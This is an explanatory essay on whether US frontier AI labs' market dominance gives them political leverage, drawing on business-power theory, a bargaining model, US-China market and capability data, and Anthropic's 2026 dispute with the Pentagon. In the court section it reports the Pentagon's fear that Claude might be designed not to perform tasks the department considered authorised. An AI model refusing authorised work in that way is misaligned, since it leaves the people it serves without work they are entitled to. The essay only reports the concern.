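# Does global market dominance give American frontier AI labs outsized political leverage?

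## What political leverage is and how a market position could produce it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The leading ones are American: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from these two countries. Nearly every other country gets its frontier AI through cloud services and programming interfaces that foreign companies run.

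Some writers on AI policy infer that companies in this position must have leverage over governments. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the labs indispensable partners for states and geopolitical actors in their own right. Rivalry with China supports the inference, because a government that hampers an American lab may fear sending the lab's customers to a Chinese one. Chinese developers publish many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. But Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, points to recent episodes in which Washington restricted access to two of Anthropic's models and OpenAI accepted government supervision of a release, which companies with strong leverage over their government would not usually tolerate.

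### Instrumental and structural power

Political leverage is the ability to get a government to do something, or to refrain from it, because refusing would leave the government worse off. A lab is not using leverage when an official follows its advice because the advice is good, or because the official already wanted the same thing.

Political scientists have argued for half a century about how companies gain political leverage. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, sort the answers into instrumental and structural power. Firms gain instrumental power by lobbying, paying for campaigns and placing sympathetic people in government. OpenAI and Anthropic both reached new highs in federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). But any rich industry can hire lobbyists,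 whether or not it dominates a market, so a lobbying success is weak evidence that dominance caused it. Dominance is still indirectly linked to political power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm both the means and a motive to acquire political power.

Structural power is influence that a firm has without acting, because officials fear what it would do, or what would happen to the economy, if they displeased it. The classic account is Charles Lindblom's, in his 1977 book *Politics and Markets* and his 1982 essay "The Market as Prison". A government in a market economy cannot order anyone to invest or hire, so it has to make investing attractive. If a new law lowers expected profits, firms invest less, jobs are lost, and voters punish whoever is in office. Politicians anticipate this and drop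 the law before anyone has lobbied against it. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight, which no party would do, however attractive it sounds to some voters. Firms don't need to conspire to have this influence, because the government fears the combined effect of thousands of separate decisions.

Businesses often lose political fights, which is a problem for this theory. Culpepper (2015) notes in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* that older scholarship struggled to reconcile these losses with the state's supposed dependence on capital. Hacker and Pierson address the problem by treating structural power as variable. It is strong when officials believe that investment will leave, and weaker when a firm's assets are hard to move. It also works only as a signal. Fear of disinvestment can rule out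 a policy, but it cannot determine which policy a government adopts instead.

Their test case is the early American welfare state. Before the Great Depression, the states made most social policy, and fear that employers would move to another state kept their leaders from pursuing reform, even where business did nothing. The Depression shifted these decisions to the federal government. Employers could not leave the country as easily as they could leave a state, so they had to rely on lobbying. The political climate was hostile to them, and Congress passed the Social Security Act despite their lobbying.

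Structural power depends on belief as much as on economics. Tasha Fairfield, in Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America* (2016), points out that for a company to have this power, policymakers have to think that a reform will damage investment, and even expert economists may disagree about whether it will. A company can therefore have structural power because officials hold a mistaken belief, and can lose it when they change their minds, even if the economy hasn't changed.

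Something like Lindblom's mechanism seems to operate in AI. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, observed that states outside the European Union had been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. But a single frontier lab is an odd fit for the theory, because Lindblom was writing about private business as a whole. Farrell and Newman, in *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), write that businesses shape the political agenda collectively and only "sometimes individually". Officials also probably fear losing a lab's technology more than its jobs.

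The British political economist Susan Strange used the same term more broadly. In a passage quoted in Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, structural power is "the power to decide how things shall be done", which includes shaping the frameworks within which states, companies and scientists have to operate. Strange traced it to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies the idea to AI and locates this power in finance, infrastructure, supply chains, standards and cloud platforms as well as in models and data. By that account, Google looks more powerful than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it owns much of this while they rent much of their computing from others. The two labs look stronger if knowledge matters most, and *Strangely inspired*, a recent attempt to update Strange's framework,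 treats control over knowledge as a key source of authority today.

Strange's 1987 article *The Persistent myth of lost hegemony* concluded that America dominated all four structures, and the labs' lead may likewise count as American power rather than the labs' own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research on Chinese military writers who saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, as an extension of American state power. If those writers were right, the American labs' lead could strengthen Washington against Beijing without strengthening the labs against Washington. Lindblom's version of structural power is easier to apply to a dispute between one lab and one government, because one can ask what the officials feared and whether they had reason to.

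### Bargaining by fallbacks

A simple bargaining model makes it easier to see when a market position should matter. It needs two ingredients: the value that both sides can create by working together, and each side's fallback, meaning what it still has if they make no deal. Suppose that a lab and a government can share a value of 100. Neither will accept less than its fallback, and they split whatever is left over evenly. If the lab's fallback is *L* and the government's is *G*, the lab gets

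*L* + (100 − *L* − *G*)/2 = 50 + (*L* − *G*)/2

The even split is an assumption, but the mathematician John Nash derived it in 1950 from a few general conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet.

| Situation | Lab's fallback | Government's fallback | Left to split | Lab gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has no good substitute | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| A rival lab offers a close substitute | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
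| No substitute, but the government can ruin the lab's other business | 0 | 10 | 90 | 45 | 55 |
| Both of the above | 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |

When the rival turns up, the first lab loses a third of its share, even though it has the same model and the same customers. The main reason to doubt that world dominance turns into leverage at home is that American labs can dominate the market together while each of them is replaceable. *Demonstrating Restraint* records that the Pentagon has made AI awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Having four suppliers gives the Pentagon a decent fallback when it bargains with any one of them.

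Replacing a supplier takes time, though. *Institutional Sources of Business Power* (2020) argues that firms gain influence when a state hands them public functions and becomes locked in over time, and it distinguishes this influence from lobbying and the fear of disinvestment. oiip's *Infrastructural Capture* says this is already happening in Washington, where essential government functions run on the systems of a handful of technology companies. In the model, lock-in means a low *G*, because an agency that has built its work around one lab's AI has a worse fallback than the number of competing labs would suggest, at least until it has rebuilt.

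The lab's own fallback matters just as much. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake*, written during Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Defense Department, compared a $200 million contract with the company's projected revenue of $18 billion for the year. Losing about 1% of revenue is a weak threat. A measure that pushed other companies to stop using Anthropic's models (the third row of the table) could hurt the company more. The government can benefit from such a threat without carrying it out, as long as the lab believes it.

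A threat of this kind can also backfire. Understanding AI warned that some contractors might drop the Pentagon rather than lose a leading AI supplier. The formula depends only on the difference between the fallbacks, so a threat helps the government only if it would hurt the lab more than the government. Suppose carrying it out would lower the lab's fallback from 30 to 0 and the government's from 10 to −20. Both lose 30, so the lab still gets 60, as it would without the threat. If the two fallbacks add up to more than 100, no deal can give both sides as much as their fallbacks, so they should walk away.

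The discussion so far concerns a government dealing with one lab. When a law binds every frontier lab, the government cannot switch from one to another. It can only do without some of what the labs offer or buy it abroad, so their joint dominance begins to matter. If market position gives the labs leverage, it should show more in fights over general rules than in disputes over a single company's contract.

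### What each side can withhold

A lab's most direct asset is its model. The lab can refuse to sell it, forbid certain uses or hold back a release. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) stresses that decisions about what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it are made mostly inside private firms. Segal thinks that technology companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A lab would risk little by doing this to a small country, but doing it to the United States would invite retaliation from the government that has the most ways to respond.

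Labs also hold expertise and information. They understand their systems better than regulators do, and lawmakers who lack expertise tend to ask the companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and other critics think this can lead to regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the industry or some firms in it. A company can also withhold what it knows. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, cite OpenAI's refusal to disclose the size, hardware, training computation or data of GPT-4. When *Architecture Without an Architect?* appeared in October 2026, American government testing of frontier models before release was still voluntary.

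Companies can also gain leverage from the investment and jobs they provide, which are central to Lindblom's theory. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, by Segal's figures, while Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The two figures measure different things, but that probably doesn't account for a thirtyfold gap, so the state could not quickly replace what the companies spend. The threat to withdraw that money is limited because a finished data centre cannot move. A lab or its partners can really only threaten not to build the next one.

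The American state can award and cancel contracts, and it can impose export controls, which make it illegal to give foreigners a product or technology without a government licence. It has used these controls on advanced chips, showing that it can limit who gets the computing power to build frontier systems. Chip policy can also favour a lab by giving it priority when supply is short. Governments grant or refuse permits for data centres and grid connections, and this authority becomes more valuable every year as the industry uses more electricity. Singh and Reuel cite a forecast that the world's data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double the level at the time of the forecast. The state can also sue, for instance under antitrust law, but this may be the weakest of its powers, because Chesterman judges that the companies' lawyers have hopelessly outgunned the government's.

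The two lists are lopsided. A lab that loses the government as a customer can find others, but it remains under the government's authority unless it moves abroad, and even then it might need an American licence to buy chips.

Sometimes neither side withholds anything. Singh and Reuel mainly argue that states and AI companies strengthen each other as well as opposing each other. States provide subsidies and protection, and companies provide military or economic capability. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026), in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, study how large technology companies take part in policymaking, and NUS's *Big tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules* reports that the researchers found fewer clashes with governments than they had expected. Fewer clashes could mean that the two sides want the same things, or that one side has stopped making demands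 of the other.

### What would count as outsized

"Outsized" could mean more leverage than other industries of similar size have. Banks, oil companies and drug makers also lobby, employ voters and warn that regulation will drive investment away. On this reading, a list of the labs' political successes is evidence of outsized leverage only if they won more than an industry such as banking would have.

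"Outsized" could also mean more leverage than democratic control can bear, so that the government could no longer restrain the labs even if voters wanted it to. The labs' leverage could meet one definition without meeting the other. Lindblom thought that ordinary business already kept market societies from becoming fully democratic, and on that view even a typical amount of corporate power is too much. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) applies the worry to AI. As the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI, restraining it would do more visible harm, and the public may side with the companies. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting development, rates this dependence as difficult to reverse and the companies' political influence as reversible. Fairfield's work on Chile's 2014 tax reform proposal gives some support to the claim that political influence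 is reversible. It argues that business influence is greatest when instrumental and structural power are both strong, but that elections and above all popular mobilisation can counteract it.

Finding out whether the labs have outsized leverage in either sense requires looking at actual disputes and asking the same four questions about each.

1. *What did each side want?* Hacker and Pierson warn that a company's public demands are often already trimmed to what it thinks it can get. A lab that wins a modest request may have given up on a larger one beforehand.
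2. *What could each side threaten?* This covers the fallbacks and what each side could do to the other's, and also whether anyone believed the threat.
3. *Who gave way?* The answer depends on where the options came from. If a lab opposes all regulation and Congress chooses the milder of two bills, the lab has won the vote and lost the argument.
4. *Does market position explain the result?* Officials may have wanted the same outcome anyway, or ordinary lobbying may have been enough. The comparison to make is with a company just as rich, with just as many lobbyists, whose product the government could replace in a week.

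## How far American labs dominate the world market

American labs are well ahead in revenue and in the quality of their best models. But since the spring of 2026, Chinese models have processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from dozens of companies.

### Revenue and users

AI companies usually report annualised revenue, which is the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. In September 2026 the research firm Rhodium Group put annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). ByteDance had the largest Chinese figure, about $4 billion, followed by Alibaba at $2.4 billion, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) at $1.8 billion, Moonshot at $1 billion, MiniMax at $800 million and DeepSeek at $500 million. *Leading AI companies*, a dataset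 from the research institute Epoch AI, also puts these six firms' combined revenue at about a tenth of the two American firms' total. This is weak confirmation, because the underlying company figures, listed in 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, are nearly the same as Rhodium's.

The American figures have risen since. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the same figure for the end of November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's at $81 billion by then. The gap is partly due to accounting. Epoch AI points out that when a customer buys through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only the share it receives, while Anthropic counts the full price. The Chinese total is also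 incomplete, because the ByteDance and Alibaba figures mostly cover sales of access to their models and not the rest of their AI business. Either problem is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between the American and Chinese totals, and the American total leaves out Google.

The Chinese labs are growing quickly from this low base. The business site Huxiu estimates in *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026) that their combined annualised revenue rose from $4 billion in December 2025 to almost $13 billion in August 2026. They grew without cutting prices. Z.ai, for example, doubled its average price and still processed more than forty times as much text. Sales abroad are an important part of the growth, at more than $2 billion by Huxiu's estimate, or roughly a sixth of total revenue. MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi both earn more than half of their revenue outside China. Even so, $2 billion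 is only around 2% of what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning worldwide.

Revenue understates how widely people use Chinese models, because the developers give many of them away. 张 reports an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of the money customers spend on its models. The rest goes to other companies that run the models on their own servers.

ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, according to the same article. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen app 170 million and DeepSeek 130 million. Monthly counts include people who use an app only once or twice a month, so the gap would be wider if all four were counted weekly. About 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it in 2025.

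### What developers run and what they pay for

In the week to 22 November 2026, the nine busiest models on OpenRouter included six Chinese models, which processed 111 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and three American ones, which processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Models outside the top nine processed about 80 trillion tokens, so the ratio for the whole platform may differ. A year earlier, the top nine had included one Chinese model.

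OpenRouter is also an unusual part of the market. Its data exclude the labs' own programming interfaces, the big cloud platforms and consumer apps, where American labs probably do most of their business. Most of its traffic now comes from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish one task and reread their own work each time. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a human user. Anyone running agents at that volume has a strong reason to pick a cheap model.

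Open-weight models handled 78% of the platform's tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year before, but closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the spending. Those shares imply that a token from a closed model costs roughly ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. The split between open and closed models only roughly matches the one between Chinese and American models, since Google and OpenAI publish some open-weight models too. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) also reports a Rhodium comparison in which most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for $0.04 to $0.50, while the strongest version of Claude costs $2 to $4.

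Spending is a better guide to leverage than token counts. A customer who pays ten times the going rate for a model presumably thinks that cheaper ones aren't good enough, and would feel its loss. Token counts mostly reflect work that several models can do.

Open-weight models can also spread without any company recording their use. One measure of their spread is the number of modified versions that developers upload to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Alibaba's Qwen family has more than 150,000 and Google's models have 83,000, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026). But not every Chinese release becomes popular. In late 2025 the American standards agency NIST found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads a month after its release as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had at the same age.

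### The capability gap

Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index and measures how long Chinese models take to match an American score. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

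Evaluators disagree about whether the American lead is growing. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, concluded that it was, and rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The Decoder suspected a political agenda and pointed to independent measurements in which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

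Two months later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which the Trump administration accused it of building with covert use of Anthropic's Claude Fable. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks. They had some grounds for this, since K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). In Moonshot's own published results, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Fable 5 on 12.

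Then CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A model that is close to the front on general tests can evidently be far behind on a skill that security agencies care about.

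Moonshot has since closed part of that gap. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performs about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June at attacking three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and it thinks the lag has stayed roughly the same since.

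A foreign government that lost access to American models would have to use models roughly half a year behind, limited to those it could download and had the chips to run. That would hurt an agency defending its networks against the newest attacks, but it might make little difference to a tax office summarising letters.

| Measure | American | Chinese | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, September 2026 | $105 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $10.5 billion (six firms) | China Money Network |
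| Users of the largest app | About 900 million a week (ChatGPT) | About 380 million a month (Doubao) | 张 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, top nine models, week to 22 November 2026 | 19 trillion | 111 trillion | Yicai Global |
| Spending on OpenRouter | Nearly three-quarters (all closed models) | Just over a quarter (all open-weight models) | OpenRouter |
| Modified versions on Hugging Face | 83,000 (Google) | More than 150,000 (Alibaba) | Munga |
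| Capability since 2023 | Every frontier model | Seven months behind on average | Epoch AI |

### Where Chinese models are gaining

In an article published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, Munga argues that Washington is competing to build the best model while neglecting a second race over whose models the world uses. She writes that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models because of cost, access and control. They can adapt these models to local languages and don't pay for each use, whereas the developer of a closed model decides how far a customer can change it.

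Munga's main statistic, the count of modified versions on Hugging Face, is worldwide and therefore a poor measure of Africa's share. The most informative evidence is a single case from Uganda. Sunflower, a multilingual model, runs on Alibaba's Qwen 3, but its developer used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run and fit on a phone. They can also handle speech, which helps where fewer people read. The case supports Munga's conclusion that developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese. It also means China's gains in Africa could reverse if American companies released better open-weight models.

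Some Americans are also switching to Chinese models. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), a July Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives several examples. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, moved many of his daily tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its launch and found it "snappier" than Fable. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to cut costs. Curt Meinhold, who runs a small technology company in North Carolina, said Chinese models cost a few cents per million tokens of output, compared with $30 to $50 for American ones, and that more than 90% of people don't need Anthropic's best.

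These are anecdotes, and the one adoption figure for the United States starts from a small base. Americans downloaded the Kimi app about 86,000 times in the week after K3's release, up 387% from roughly 18,000 the week before. Still, a technology chief at a well-known software company would not settle for a weak product. If he can do much of his work on a Chinese model, price will probably decide a good deal of other business too.

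### Competition among the American labs

In November 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described a market where a customer could easily replace any leading lab. The top four labs were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. In blind user comparisons, the best model's answer had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth's. OpenAI's GPT-4 had no equal a year earlier, but 16 labs had since passed its original version, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

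When products are that similar, economists expect something close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more customer. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was near that point but warned that it might not last, because training a model is very expensive and copying it costs almost nothing, which favours companies that already have the most customers.

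Anthropic and OpenAI earn 89% of the combined revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to an analysis by The Information, reported by The Decoder. The sample excludes Google, so the figure overstates concentration in the whole market, but the two companies plainly dominate model sales by independent labs. They also charge far more than their Chinese competitors and still receive most of the spending, which is hard to reconcile with Bertrand competition, in which rivals undercut each other until prices fall to cost, at the top of the market.

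The fierce price competition has moved to open-weight models. In August 2026, Z.ai put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and published its weights the same day. Other companies were selling access to it within hours. By mid-September, according to 张, 26 other companies were selling it, eight of them for less than Z.ai, and Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter had fallen from 88% to 22% in twenty days. Other companies can't undercut Anthropic or OpenAI this way, because neither lab publishes the weights of its best models.

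The lead still changes hands as often as it did in 2024. Anthropic briefly held first place in March 2024, Google displaced OpenAI that August, and OpenAI soon took the top spot back. In July 2026 Fable 5 ranked first, and by late November Parekh gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same score for model quality. Parekh calls the contest a two-horse race, but that seems unfair to Google, which has its own models, chips and cloud.

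Switching models is easy for a developer who reaches every model through one connection, as OpenRouter's customers do. It takes longer for an organisation that has tested its software, trained its staff and passed its security reviews with one model. If that organisation does switch, the obvious replacement is a comparable model from another American lab.

### Dependence on computing suppliers

The labs are also large customers that depend heavily on their suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At an annual rate, that is about three-fifths of the revenue Rhodium attributed to Anthropic in September. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to future computing at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion.

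Much of this money goes to competitors. Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI must give Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also rents computing capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. It would probably not do so if it had plenty of alternatives, which suggests that capacity is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together accounted for 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google and Meta owned about a third.

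American control of chips is firmer than American control of models. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than half of the cloud market, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026). Epoch AI studied Chinese labs' job advertisements and found that the labs still rely on Nvidia, though they are exploring domestic chips. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, says it trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese processors.

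The companies that own this hardware do not necessarily want American labs to win. Bresnick describes American-owned data centres that rent out American chips to firms serving Chinese models to customers around the world. At least 16 providers based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model. One of them is Amazon, which earns money whether a customer picks Claude or DeepSeek and so has much less reason than Anthropic to fear a switch. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, which may slow their training, but American firms can still run the finished models. Moonshot stands to profit when they run its K3 model. Its licence requires any company that earns more than $20 million a year and sells access to K3 to negotiate a commercial agreement, and Moonshot is reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of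 their K3 revenue.

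## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop its last two restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused. By the end of September, Anthropic still had the restrictions in place, and the Pentagon had taken Claude off its systems. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested.

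### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, largely through Palantir, a data-analysis company and major military contractor. Anthropic earned a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

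Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. The military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it.

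The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

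On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services, ordering officials to include "any lawful use" language. In February, reporters revealed that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already assured the department that the company had no objection to that use.

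Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to comply. It is hard to see how one company could be both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

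### The supply-chain-risk label

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban covered Google, a Pentagon supplier that also provides Anthropic with computing power.

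Some accounts date the label to February and others to March because Hegseth announced it before his officials did the paperwork. Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the label on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. The label's legal date is therefore 3 March. Two days later, by Lin's account, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates that order to 6 March.

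Officials usually apply the label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026). Hegseth imposed it on Anthropic under two separate laws. Congress passed the older one, Section 3252 of the military code, in 2010. It allows the secretary to exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence work or commanding forces, when there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or subvert them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no milder measure would work, and notify Congress. Section 3252 does not allow him to ban a supplier from other agencies, or to make contractors give up unrelated dealings with that supplier.

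Hegseth used the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to bar the department and its contractors from using Claude in the department's information systems. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
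| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November 2026 | Blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

### How the courts split

Lin's March injunction restored the situation as it stood before 27 February but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers by lawful means. Two weeks later, the appeals court in Washington saw the stakes differently. In its order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained "vital AI technology" during the war with Iran. MeriTalk reported that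 the two decisions left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

In August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic might have a back door into installed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic, a claim based largely on the company's criticism of the department in the press.

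Lin also thought the security rationale was a pretext. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael had called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat on 2 March. He may have been using the security-risk label to gain leverage in the negotiations, in which case it wasn't a judgement about sabotage.

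The appeals court nonetheless upheld the other designation in September. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The concern was more about future models than installed ones. At the hearing in May, Katsas had said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, had called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reported. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

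The two courts disagree about whether Anthropic was dangerous, but their orders conflict less than their reasoning. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot make those contractors drop Anthropic altogether. Trump's order to the other agencies remains blocked. The orders therefore protect Anthropic from the measures that threatened its business beyond the Pentagon.

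On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words gave a different picture of the threats Congress had in mind. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again.

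### Replacing Claude

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting, and hours before the first American strikes on Iran. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote a few days later that OpenAI had been trying to calm things down, but that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Amodei called the safeguards in the deal "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

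The deal's value as a comparison depends on whether OpenAI won the terms the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought it had not. The published excerpt of the agreement referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but in her reading it gave OpenAI no independent right to forbid a lawful use. If she is right, the Pentagon got from OpenAI roughly what it had demanded from Anthropic.

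GenAI.mil had opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department had since arranged to add ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Hegseth's remark about having many other suppliers was a credible threat because the department already had replacements for much of its office work.

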